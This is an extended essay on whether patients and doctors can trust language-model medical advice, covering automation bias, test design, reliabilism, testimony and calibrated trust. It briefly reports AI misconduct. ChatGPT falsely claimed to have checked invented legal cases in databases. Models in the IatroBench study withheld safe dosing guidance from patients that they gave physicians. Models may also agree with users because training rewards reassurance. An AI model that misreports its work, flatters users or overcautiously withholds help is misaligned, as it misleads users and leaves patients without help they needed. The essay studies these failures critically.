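The Oxford participants tended to be more confident about how urgent a case was when they had judged it correctly. But those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better. A hospital that asks patients whether they liked its chatbot will therefore learn little about whether it helped them.

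Visible reasoning may make bad advice more persuasive. Many models show a thinking trace, or a summary of one, with phrases such as "I initially assumed" or "on reflection". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such traces make a model look like a person working through a problem. If users also believe that computers are more objective than people, they may let the model's judgement replace their own. Yet the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a smaller model may have written the summary.

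The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues present no new data, and they don't claim that a trace always increases deference. They describe an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people who saw AI explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. They conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons.

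That goes too far for a professional who can check the reasons. Suppose the GP reads in a model's answer that a drug is safe because the patient's kidneys work normally. She can check this against his latest blood test and reject the advice if the claim is wrong, even if the stated reason had nothing to do with how the model produced the answer. The man with the sore back may not know his kidney function, so the same answer could reassure him even though he can't check it.

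### Why rare errors can be harder to catch

Automation bias can come from sound reasoning as well as laziness. If a model is nearly always right, a GP who disagrees with it has good reason to suspect that she is mistaken. Suppose that 80 per cent of wrong answers look wrong to her, and so do 10 per cent of right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from a poor model and 1,000 from a good one.

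| | 20 per cent of answers wrong | 1 per cent of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that look wrong to her | 160 of 200 | 8 of 10 |
| Right answers that look wrong to her | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Chance that an answer that looks wrong is wrong | 67 per cent | 7 per cent |

She is equally skilled in both cases, but with the good model her suspicions are usually wrong. She may learn to ignore them and then miss all ten errors. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

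A more accurate model can still be safer overall. The GP could miss ten wrong answers from the good model, while 40 wrong answers from the poor one look right to her. The danger is greatest when accuracy improves a little but checking gets much worse. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong and she catches 40, ten reach patients. If a new version makes 20 errors but she catches only six, 14 reach patients.

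Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make errors harder to catch, but their study did not measure this. A hospital could test this by recording what share of the model's errors its doctors catch before and after the model improves.

The GP can look up the answer in a guideline instead of choosing between her own judgement and the model's. With the good model, she would look up 107 answers to find eight errors. At five minutes per answer, she would spend a little over an hour for each error found. That would be worthwhile for a dangerous drug, but probably not for the wording of a diet sheet.

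### Designing a test

A hospital should test the product with the people who will use it. For a patient chatbot, that means patients who write their own messages and can answer the model's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest an easier first step, scripting the patient's replies in advance. Scripted replies would let the model ask for a missing fact, but they couldn't show whether a real patient would understand the question or follow the advice.

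The control group should have what users would have without the model. In the Oxford study that included the NHS website, and a GP should have her usual reference works and be able to write to a specialist. Hospitals should usually assign clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, as the Nairobi trial did, because a clinician who learns from the tool will treat her other patients differently too. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of AI visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinical officers were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

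Outcomes should be weighted by the harm they could do. Wu and colleagues counted a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. They chose these weights for giving stable rankings of models, so a hospital should ask its own doctors and patients what weights they would use. Where the real outcome is too rare to measure, as in Nairobi, specialists who don't know which group a patient was in can grade the clinician's decisions. They should look at what the clinician prescribed or ordered as well as what she wrote.

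The hospital also needs to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice separately, because different mixes of the two errors can produce the same overall score. Suppose two clinics each receive 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that doctors who reject wrong advice always make the right decision instead, and that those who reject right advice always make a wrong one.

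| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice wrongly rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong advice wrongly accepted | 90 | 10 |
| Right decisions in the end | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

Clinic A's doctors accept almost all of the model's advice and need a reason to check it, such as a rule that they read the guideline before prescribing a high-risk drug. Clinic B's doctors are good at spotting errors but ignore too much good advice, so the hospital might show them fewer, clearer recommendations. One answer can contain both good and bad advice, so the hospital should count each recommendation separately.

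To see whether the model changed a doctor's mind, researchers can ask her to write down her own plan before she sees its answer. This may make her think harder than usual, so they should do it for only some of the cases. They may also need to plant wrong answers, using written cases to protect patients. If 1 per cent of the model's answers are wrong, doctors would have to review about 3,000 answers to see 30 errors. With an error planted in every fifth answer, they would have to review only 150, but they will probably be more alert than usual, so the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

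A legal aid clinic could use the same design for workers with overtime claims. Half would use the model and half would use the clinic's usual leaflet, and a lawyer would check whether each person had worked out the right deadline. The clinic should also follow up with people who stop halfway, since they can miss the deadline too.

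## Deciding whether a reliable answer counts as knowledge

Suppose the man with the sore back understands the model's answer and believes that ibuprofen can strain his kidneys while he is taking lisinopril. His belief is true, but he bases it only on the model's answer. He hasn't read the leaflet, asked a pharmacist or found out how often the model is right about drugs.

Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that ibuprofen is a risk. Those who think he doesn't also disagree about what he lacks. The second disagreement matters in practice because a hospital could supply some of the things he might lack but not others.

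### A process that is usually right

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism is the theory most favourable to him. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or how it works. A child who recognises her mother's voice can be justified in believing that her mother is home, even if she can't explain how she recognises it.

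*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck. If a reliable machine made the cup and you still have the machine tomorrow, you can expect another good one. Likewise, if a reliable process gave the man his answer, his next question about medicines will probably get a true answer too.

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such processes epistemically opaque. If a scientist had to follow every step of a simulation before believing that the Arctic will get warmer, she could never justifiably believe it. Under their version of the theory, computational reliabilism, she is justified if the simulation is reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine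 learning and looks for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, such as performance measures and the competence of the people who built it. Language models are opaque in the same sense, since nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a sentence about ibuprofen.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require a researcher to give reasons for thinking that a particular check makes a simulation reliable. They discuss four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a track record, and expert knowledge. The table splits the first into two and adds the nearest equivalents for a medical language model.

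| Source | For a simulation | For a medical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | The program computes its probabilities correctly, which doesn't make them medically right |
| Validation | The results match measurements | The answers match known ones, and trials show that users do better |
| Robustness analysis | Quite different models give the same result | Several language models agree, though they may share errors from similar text |
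| Track record | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | Records of use, such as those from Utah and Nairobi |
| Expert knowledge | Experienced modellers judge it sound | Specialists review its answers |

They regard expert knowledge alone as a rather weak source because it can be idiosyncratic, and they regard verification and validation as stronger. Evidence that a language model is reliable has to come almost entirely from validation, because no equation connects the probabilities of words with a drug's effect on the kidneys.

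*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) argues that the theory should count the reader as part of the process whose reliability it measures, because a computer's output becomes a belief only when somebody reads it. In one example, a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a trained operator who knows the system's limits is more cautious. The operator's way of forming a belief can therefore be reliable and the novice's unreliable, even though both read the same display. The Oxford trial fits this view well, because the models working alone named relevant conditions far more often than their users did.

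Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process has to be more reliable when more is at stake. Suppose you see a long queue at your bank on Friday and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank opens on Saturday. If a late deposit would be disastrous, you may not seem to know until you have checked. On this view, the man could know the answer about ibuprofen while he is merely curious and stop knowing it when he picks up the tablets. Philosophers who find that absurd can say that he knows it all along but should still check before he takes them.

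Most patients can't assess a model's reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt would give this job to certifiers, independent institutions that examine how the system works with its intended users. Certifiers would also need a description of the main design choices to know where errors could come from. Schmidt and Blatt take this requirement from Ramón Alvarado, whose *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) examines the use of computational reliabilism to justify trust in machine learning.

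### Which questions the rate covers

Before anyone can say how reliable a process is, they have to specify the process. All the descriptions below fit what the man did. The percentages are invented.

| Description of the process | True answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot a question | 85 |
| Asking this model about medicines | 92 |
| Asking this model whether two very common drugs interact | 99 |
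| Asking this model this exact question, once | 100 |

Philosophers call this the generality problem. If justification requires 95 per cent reliability, the man is justified under the last two descriptions but not under the first two. Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because it covers only a single answer, which happened to be true. By that method every true belief, including a lucky guess, would come from a perfectly reliable process.

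One proposed solution to the generality problem is to choose the description of a belief-forming process statistically, using whatever factors affect the rate of true beliefs. In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson prove that this either gives no definite result or makes "reliable" mean the same as "true".

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, discusses an image-recognition system that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. He thinks someone can still be justified in believing such a system about an upright bus. He would measure reliability over inputs similar to the actual one and over answers with similar content. In the man's case, that means measuring it over questions about common pairs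 of drugs to which the model replied with a warning.

Buijsman would also count the cases in which the system should have given that answer but didn't. Those cases seem less relevant to the man. Suppose 100 pairs of drugs interact, and the model warns about only 60 of them but never gives a false warning. A patient who gets a warning has excellent reason to believe it. The 40 missed interactions matter to patients who get no warning, because they may assume the drugs are safe to combine.

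The same system can be reliable for one person and not for another. Buijsman cites software that identified people's gender from photographs with about 99 per cent accuracy for white men but as low as 65.3 per cent for the worst-served group. A system can also become unreliable over time, as programs that predicted demand for products did when the pandemic changed what people bought. Buijsman's approach is somewhat vague about which questions are similar enough to the man's, but it rules out using high average accuracy to support an answer about a rare drug.

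### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that models are generally reliable but denies that trusting them gives knowledge. His argument has four steps:

1. An outcome is safe if it could not easily fail to occur, and people should rely on something only if the outcome they want from it is safe.
2. Knowledge also requires safety. A person who knows something has formed the belief in a way that could not easily have made it false.
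3. A language model could easily give a false answer, even if it seldom does.
4. A belief that rests only on a model's answer is therefore not knowledge.

Pritchard illustrates the difference between safety and reliability with a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Parachutists carry a second parachute because two could not easily fail on the same jump.

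His other main example is a lottery ticket. Someone who thinks only about the long odds can be almost certain that her ticket has lost, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know. Whether she knows depends on how little would have to change for her belief to be false. Error rates can't explain the difference, because a newspaper that misprinted one result in 100,000 would be wrong more often than someone who assumed that every ticket in a national lottery had lost.

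The third step rests on hallucinations. Pritchard argues that a model produces true answers by default, because its training leads it to imitate what knowledgeable people write. But he calls it "epistemically indifferent", a term he takes from Johan Fredrikzon, so it can also produce wildly false answers in surprising places. He also cites an experiment in which changes too small for people to see made a system describe an image wrongly. Buijsman cites the same experiment as an example of an adversarial attack, which means deliberately altering an image to cause an error. An error that requires deliberate tampering is weaker evidence of what could easily happen in ordinary use.

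### Could the answer about ibuprofen easily have been false?

The flaw in Pritchard's parachute affects every jump, but a model's tendency to invent birthdays need not affect its answer about ibuprofen. The warning about ibuprofen appears much more often in the training text than a stranger's birthday does. The third step therefore has to be tested question by question.

Ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys is stable, so the man's belief could hardly have become false because the facts changed. He could still have formed a different, false belief if the model had given another answer. With other questions, the facts could have changed while the model's answer stayed the same. The table applies both tests to three true answers.

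| True answer | Could the model easily have answered differently? | Could the facts easily have changed without changing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can strain the kidneys of someone on lisinopril | Probably not | No |
| The recommended dose of a drug that a regulator is reviewing | Probably not | Yes |
| A reaction between two drugs, known from one case report | Yes | Probably not |

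Only the first answer looks safe. Pritchard could reply that the man believes all three answers on the same basis, that the model gave them, and can't tell the safe answers from the others. But Pritchard's own newspaper example uses a narrower standard. A newspaper can be careful with lottery results and careless with celebrity gossip, and a reader who believes all of it still learns that her ticket lost, because, as Pritchard points out, newspapers go to great lengths to print the right lottery results. Safety should depend on the kind of claim for a model too.

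A hospital can test part of this by rewording the question many times. If the answer stays the same, the model could not easily have given another one. Pritchard's worry will sometimes be justified, as it was for one medical model whose answers often changed when researchers reordered the options.

The most likely source of error may be the man himself. If he had forgotten to mention lisinopril, the model might have told him that ibuprofen was fine for a sore back, and he would have believed it. So his belief about what to take could easily have been false, no matter how firmly the model links the two drugs. Software that reads his prescriptions would make the belief safer without any change to the model.

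### What a retraction reveals

Pritchard supports the charge of indifference by noting that a model usually withdraws a false answer as soon as a user points out the error. He argues that a model trying to deceive would have defended the answer, and that conceding so readily also suggests the model was not simply confused. He concludes that the model was applying a faulty standard for a good answer, one that did not require accuracy.

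How to interpret a retraction also depends on how the model responds when users challenge true answers. Suppose users challenge 100 false answers and 100 true ones. If the model withdraws 90 of each, it is just giving way to the user, and Pritchard's diagnosis of indifference looks right. If it withdraws 90 false answers and only 10 true ones, it separates true from false fairly well when challenged, which doesn't look like indifference. Pritchard describes only the response to false answers, which fits both possibilities.

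Models don't always retract an answer when challenged, either. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus recounts that one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Whether a model retracts its answer or stands by it, the reply may depend more on post-training, which can reward agreeing with or reassuring the user, than on whatever produced the first answer.

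### Answers with independent support

Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He denies that people can gain knowledge by trusting a model with no other basis for the belief, but accepts that they can gain it by using a model if they also have independent support. If the man opens the leaflet and finds the warning, he knows that ibuprofen is a risk. The model still helped him, because he might not have looked otherwise.

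This allowance may cover more than a user's own checks. The parachutist's second parachute keeps her safe even if she doesn't inspect the first one in mid-air. Similarly, a pharmacy could compare every answer its chatbot gives about drug interactions with a database and withhold any that disagree. The man would do nothing differently, but he could no longer so easily receive a false answer. The newspaper reader doesn't watch the lottery draw either, because the newspaper checks the result for her. A product with good checks could therefore pass Pritchard's test on the questions those checks cover, even if the model inside it would fail alone.

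### Reasons the believer can grasp

Internalists think that reliability and safety are not enough for knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) defends the view that a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer has access to good reasons for it. Someone who accepts Pythagoras' theorem because every textbook contains it has a reliable belief, while someone who follows the proof has what Hila calls reflective knowledge, because she can see why the theorem is true. On this account, language models reliably pass on information whose basis people established earlier, but they don't pass on an understanding of why it is true.

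By this standard, the man doesn't know that ibuprofen is a risk. If he asked the model why, he might read that ibuprofen narrows the vessels that carry blood into the kidneys' filters, while lisinopril widens the vessels that carry it out, so the pressure in the filters drops. This explanation is correct and he can follow it, but it comes from the same source as the advice, and a false one could have been just as easy to follow. It gives him new evidence only if he can check part of it, for instance in a textbook.

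If applied strictly, the same standard would mean that he learns almost nothing from his doctor, since few patients can assess the reasons for her advice. Hila avoids this result by limiting the duty to apply the highest standards to people's own areas of competence. Elsewhere they can depend on others, provided they consistently assess how reliable their sources are. The GP should therefore understand why the two drugs are a bad combination, while the man only has to judge his source. He hasn't done that yet, but a hospital could help by telling him how the model performed on questions like his.

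Hila's main concern is that if professionals such as GPs also accept correct answers without understanding the reasons for them, fewer people will be able to notice when accepted medical advice is wrong, or to improve it. A reliabilist can share this concern and still think that the man knows about ibuprofen, because a society can lose understanding while each of its members holds more true beliefs than before.

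### Whether a model can testify

When the doctor warns the man about ibuprofen, he learns from testimony, and on one view he may believe her unless he has a reason not to. If a model can't testify, he may not be entitled to trust its answers by default, and would need positive grounds to think it reliable, as he would with an unfamiliar instrument.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines can't testify:

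- A speaker must intend to tell somebody something.
- Others must be able to hold the speaker responsible for whether it is true.
- The speaker must be someone whom a hearer can trust, rather than merely rely on.

Freiman agrees that a model has none of these properties. But the first assumption is doubtful even for people, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death and which she did not write to inform the public. The second assumption is harder to give up. When a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user, but responsibility for a language model's errors may be spread over so many people that it is hard to find anyone to blame.

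Someone can deny that machines testify and still accept that people learn from them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", yet thinks that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has good reason to believe it.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for AI outputs that express a claim, were generated without another person's direct involvement, and seem to the user much like a human's words. This describes a chatbot's answers well, but it is too generous as a definition of how people gain knowledge. Freiman adds only that the claim must be true, so a model that correctly guessed a stranger's birthday would give its user knowledge of the date. The definition needs a further condition, such as reliability or safety.

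Pritchard also argues that an informant deserves the kind of trust people place in each other only if she believes what she tells them. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they learned she didn't believe it, even though every lesson was correct. Pritchard argues that a language model doesn't understand its own output, so it can't believe or disbelieve it, and in this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether models understand.

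Even if he is right, the argument doesn't show that the man lacks knowledge. Pritchard himself writes that the pupils "can and should rely on" what the teacher tells them, and people learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no beliefs. A model's lack of beliefs makes it a mistake to trust it as one would trust a friend, but whether its answers can give knowledge depends on how they connect with the facts.

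### Familiar ways of judging a source

The man still has to decide whether to believe the answer on his screen. Magnus examines five methods people use to judge websites, experts and other familiar sources, and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

| Method | Why it works for familiar sources | Magnus's objection for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources have earned their reputation | A chatbot has a model of what people write, not of the world |
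| Style | People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics | A chatbot can produce the style without the physics |
| Plausibility | A sincere, plausible claim may be good enough when little is at stake | Wild claims can still be rejected, but a guess looks the same as a firm assertion |
| Testing on known facts | A source that is right about what you know is probably right a little beyond it | Accuracy can stop anywhere, and earlier questions affect later answers |
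| Comparing sources | Independent sources seldom make the same mistake | Other chatbots add little, and with traditional sources nobody needs the chatbot |

Magnus tried the fourth method on ChatGPT in 2023, using an obscure philosophical thesis that only a handful of papers mention. When he asked about the thesis directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he asked first about a well-known related argument and then about the thesis, it answered the first question well but made up several paragraphs in answer to the second. A user who had checked the first answer would have had more confidence in the made-up one.

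His point about style matters most for patients. Fluent medical prose is no longer evidence that the writer has studied medicine.

The man is too pessimistic about comparing answers. In the SimpleQA trial, asking the same question twice exposed most of the errors made by three of the four models. Repeating a question can't expose an error that a model makes every time, so he can treat different answers as a warning but shouldn't treat matching answers as proof. Comparing a chatbot's answer with a leaflet is also useful, because asking a question in his own words can lead him to the right paragraph of the leaflet.

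One reader can use all five methods at a screen. A hospital can also test the model on its own questions. Magnus doubts that a single accuracy figure would mean much, because chatbots change often and their accuracy varies with the topic and the wording. That is a good reason to test by topic and to repeat the tests after each update. Magnus argues that people need better strategies than the ones they bring from older sources, but doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted.

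### Bullshit and pattern completion

Magnus also calls chatbots' output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his words are true, because he wants something else, such as admiration, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. The 2024 paper *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes the same charge.

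Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, replies that a model can't strictly be a bullshitter because it has no motives. The dispute is partly about the definition of the word, since Magnus counts any statement produced without concern for truth as bullshit, whether or not there is a motive behind it. Pritchard still thinks the comparison is apt because a model, like a bullshitter who mostly tells the truth, could easily have said something false.

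His own point about motives weakens this comparison. A truthful bullshitter is unsafe because he will say something false as soon as it would impress people more. If a model has no such motives, its errors must have other causes, such as facts that were rare in its training text, and these affect some questions much more than others. Post-training could have a similar effect to a bullshitter's motives if raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, but a hospital can check for this by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right.

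In the same article, Pritchard describes an alarm clock that works 99 per cent of the time but sometimes fails for no apparent reason, and he considers it unsafe. If one unexplained failure in every hundred uses makes a source unsafe, many doctors would be unsafe too. Pritchard distinguishes experts by their effort to be accurate. That effort helps a patient if it makes errors less likely or easier to correct, and both effects can be measured in doctors and models.

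Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their case on how models work, describing text generation as a walk through a network of words in which no step involves a judgement about truth. They list seven differences from human judgement: models lack perception, an understanding of situations, lived experience, motives, causal reasoning, awareness of their own uncertainty, and values. On their account, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a common phrase, not reporting an internal state.

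Some experiments count against the strongest version of this view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on written records of the board game Othello. Magnus reports that they found compelling evidence that the model had an internal representation of the board when it suggested a move. Learning to continue a sequence can therefore produce a representation of what the sequence describes. Magnus answers that a chatbot learns from all kinds of text, so what it learns about playing Othello is mixed with material about Shakespeare's play and the history of the game, which can lead it astray. Magnus thus gives a reason to expect mistakes, but concedes that a language model can represent more than words.

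The 2022 work on uncertainty by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that true and false answers look different inside a model. Current models can also selectively decline to answer, as they did when researchers removed the answer from a document. Selective refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models "must always produce an output", though it doesn't show that models are aware of anything.

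Better accuracy would not answer their main complaint, which is that people receive conclusions without evaluating them. They therefore define Epistemia so that it persists even when every answer is true. The man accepted the warning about ibuprofen without evaluating it. He would have done much the same with his doctor's advice, but she would have evaluated it before giving it. Pharmacologists evaluated the evidence behind the model's warning years earlier, when they studied the two drugs and published their findings. But possibly nobody has checked that the model reported those findings correctly, unless a hospital or a developer made that someone's job.

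## Deciding how much weight to give the model's word

A GP who consults a model has to decide how far its answer should change her mind, whatever philosophers conclude about knowledge. Engineers faced much the same problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models.

### Matching reliance to performance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use automatic systems. Reliance is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. The paper calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on a navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

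Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A GP may trust a model but not use it because her waiting room is full, or rely on it without much trust because no specialist will reply before the weekend. A hospital that counts log-ins measures reliance, and can't infer trust from those counts.

A doctor's trust in a system can fail to match its abilities in several ways. Lee and See call the overall match "calibration", so their term describes the doctor's trust, not the model's stated confidence. They also want good resolution, which means that her trust changes about as much as the system's ability does. If a model is right about 99 per cent of common drug pairs and 70 per cent of rare ones, a GP who is 90 per cent confident in its answers on common pairs and 88 per cent confident on rare ones has poor resolution. Her trust should also be specific to a task and a time.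 She might rely on the model for drug interactions but not for skin lesions, and reassess that after an update.

Being suspicious by nature is a poor substitute for this kind of matching. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent.

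Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). The GP can learn about a language model's performance from tests and its purpose from the seller, but she can learn little about its process. Trust based on one kind of information tends to be fragile, so a single well-publicised mistake could lead her clinic to abandon a good tool.

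### Right answers accepted for bad reasons

Karnatak and colleagues object that counting how often people rightly or wrongly accept answers in a test leaves out why they accept them. One doctor may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because it looks authoritative on the screen.

Including plenty of wrong answers in the test will catch a doctor who accepts anything fluent, but a doctor can still get a perfect score for a bad reason. Suppose a product puts a green tick beside any answer with at least three citations, and in the hospital's test every correct answer happens to have at least three and every wrong one has fewer. A doctor who follows the tick gets all 100 cases right. Then an update adds citations to every answer, and she starts accepting all the wrong ones. Her reliance matched the system's performance during the test, but she had no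 good reason to expect the match to last.

Karnatak and colleagues call this misinformed deference, because the doctor pays attention to a signal that doesn't reflect whether the answer is right. They distinguish it from uninformed deference, where she accepts the answer because that is easiest. The usual remedy is to make people pause before they accept an answer. This suits a doctor who defers because it is easiest, but it may make things worse for one who uses the pause to look at the tick again. That doctor needs a prompt to open the cited source.

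### What could make a system trustworthy

If matching behaviour isn't enough, the doctor needs grounds for relying on the system, and philosophers disagree about what those are. Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from the system's function. On their account, a person is trustworthy if she has a strong disposition to meet her obligations. An AI system has no good will or character, but its function sets standards for it, much as a heart ought to pump blood.

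A function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of success. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program that can't recognise the most common tumours because of a flaw in its design. It works as designed, yet nobody should call it trustworthy. Programs of that type continue to exist because they find tumours, so finding tumours is also their function, and this function takes priority when it conflicts with the design.

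This works well for a tumour detector, but the function of a general chatbot is less clear. Its developer may describe it as a source of information, but it may succeed more because people enjoy talking to it. If so, a chatbot could fulfil its function even when it wrongly reassures a man that he can take ibuprofen.

Critics raised a similar problem about YouTube's recommender, which could be excellent at keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that such a recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. Their view is consistent, but it means a hospital learns nothing from the label "trustworthy AI" until the seller states the task.

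Kelp and Simion also reject the view that people can only rely on AI, not trust it. They argue that Kant's neighbours could only predict his habits, whereas a patient can expect more of a diagnostic program because there are facts about what it should do. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, instead requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion answer that well-meaning people and reliable parts can still form a system that treats some groups unjustly. The dispute matters for deciding whom to blame, but the GP needs the same evidence about the program's answers whichever side is right.

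Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, argues that confidence in a system is justified only if it came from a reliable way of assessing such systems. Suppose a company installs copies of a program in many hospitals, and after a year each copy has an 80 per cent chance of still meeting its standard. A doctor who is 80 per cent confident in her copy has the right level of confidence. She was just lucky if she took the figure from a sales brochure, but she is justified if she used a method that usually brings doctors close to the true chance.

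This explains what was wrong with following the green tick, which was a poor method that happened to give good results. Ferrario also allows for change over time, because new drugs and new kinds of patients can make a program worse after its release. Few doctors can test for this themselves, so they may have to use certificates from independent auditors or reports from other users. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance. Ferrario concedes that its value is mostly theoretical, though researchers can estimate it from a system's history of failures and retraining.

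### Three conditions for warranted reliance

Karnatak and colleagues ask what a system must give a particular user, at the moment she reads a particular answer, for her reliance to be warranted. They assume that the system is accurate and add three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility.** The system signals the limits of its competence in a way she can act on, and keeps doing so when she questions the answer.
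- **Epistemic access.** She can inspect the grounds for the answer and challenge it.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system recognises her as someone with knowledge and legitimate questions, and doesn't discount her because of who she is.

IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark by Gringras, tests whether cautious models harm people by withholding help. It covers 60 clinical scenarios and 3,600 responses from six models. In 22 of the scenarios, Gringras presented the same clinical facts once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave the physician more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got only advice to seek professional help. The scenarios concerned people who had no access to that help or had already tried it.

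The patient's case seems to fail all three conditions. He can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it, so he doesn't know the limits of the answer. Nothing on the screen explains the refusal or offers a way to contest it. The model's response also depends on his status, although his need is at least as great as the psychiatrist's. Ordinary safety tests may miss this kind of harm. An automated judge found no harm from omission in 73 per cent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

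There can be good reasons to answer patients and psychiatrists differently, since a patient may misapply a dosing schedule and has nobody to monitor him. Karnatak and colleagues allow such differences if the system makes them explicit and they have a sound basis. A user's claim to be a psychiatrist is a weak basis when the model can't verify it.

### Are all three conditions necessary?

Karnatak and colleagues argue that strength on one condition can't make up for failure on another. Stating uncertainty clearly doesn't help a patient whose experience the system ignores, and listing every source doesn't correct false confidence. They are right that these are separate faults, which a single overall score could hide. But a user may still have adequate grounds for accepting a particular answer from a system with one of these faults.

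Access is the easiest condition to doubt. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring system should be explainable, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. They think a diagnostic system need not be particularly explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. Patients already act on blood-test results without being able to inspect the laboratory. They can rely on a pharmacy chatbot in the same way if its answers are checked against a drug database, as long as somebody has the access they lack.

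Expressing doubt matters most when a system is less accurate on some questions and the user can't tell which. A unit converter that has passed thousands of tests can be worth relying on even if it never expresses doubt. A general chatbot answers questions about common and rare drugs in the same fluent prose, so its user needs some warning when an answer is less likely to be right.

Users also need to be able to interpret a model's warnings. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant used by more than 2,200 professionals. When it had about 50 reports to draw on, it declined 40 to 70 per cent of questions, and users concluded that the system was weak. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10 per cent, and users could treat a refusal as information about the evidence.

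The condition about injustice needs the most care. If the system unfairly gives a patient a poor answer, that is a good reason to change the system or not to buy it, but not a reason for the psychiatrist to doubt the dosing instructions she read. She does have reason to doubt them if the system also discounts what patients report about their symptoms, because its advice about those patients will then be less accurate.

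The three conditions work better as questions for a buyer to ask than as requirements for every answer. Karnatak and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the required level of each condition depend on the context. An independent test can also provide some of the grounds that the screen doesn't.

### Authority without beliefs

People give extra weight to sources they regard as authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether an AI system can be an authority. On belief-based views, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, which would probably exclude a language model. On functional views, an authority only needs to be in a better position to provide reliable information.

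Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority. An authority is a source that is in a substantially better position than you on some subject, that is able and prepared to help you with it, and that you correctly recognise as such. Authority is therefore relative to the person, so a GP can be an authority on blood pressure for a patient but not for a cardiologist. Lange thinks some AI systems already play this role, and takes that as a reason to reject the belief-based view.

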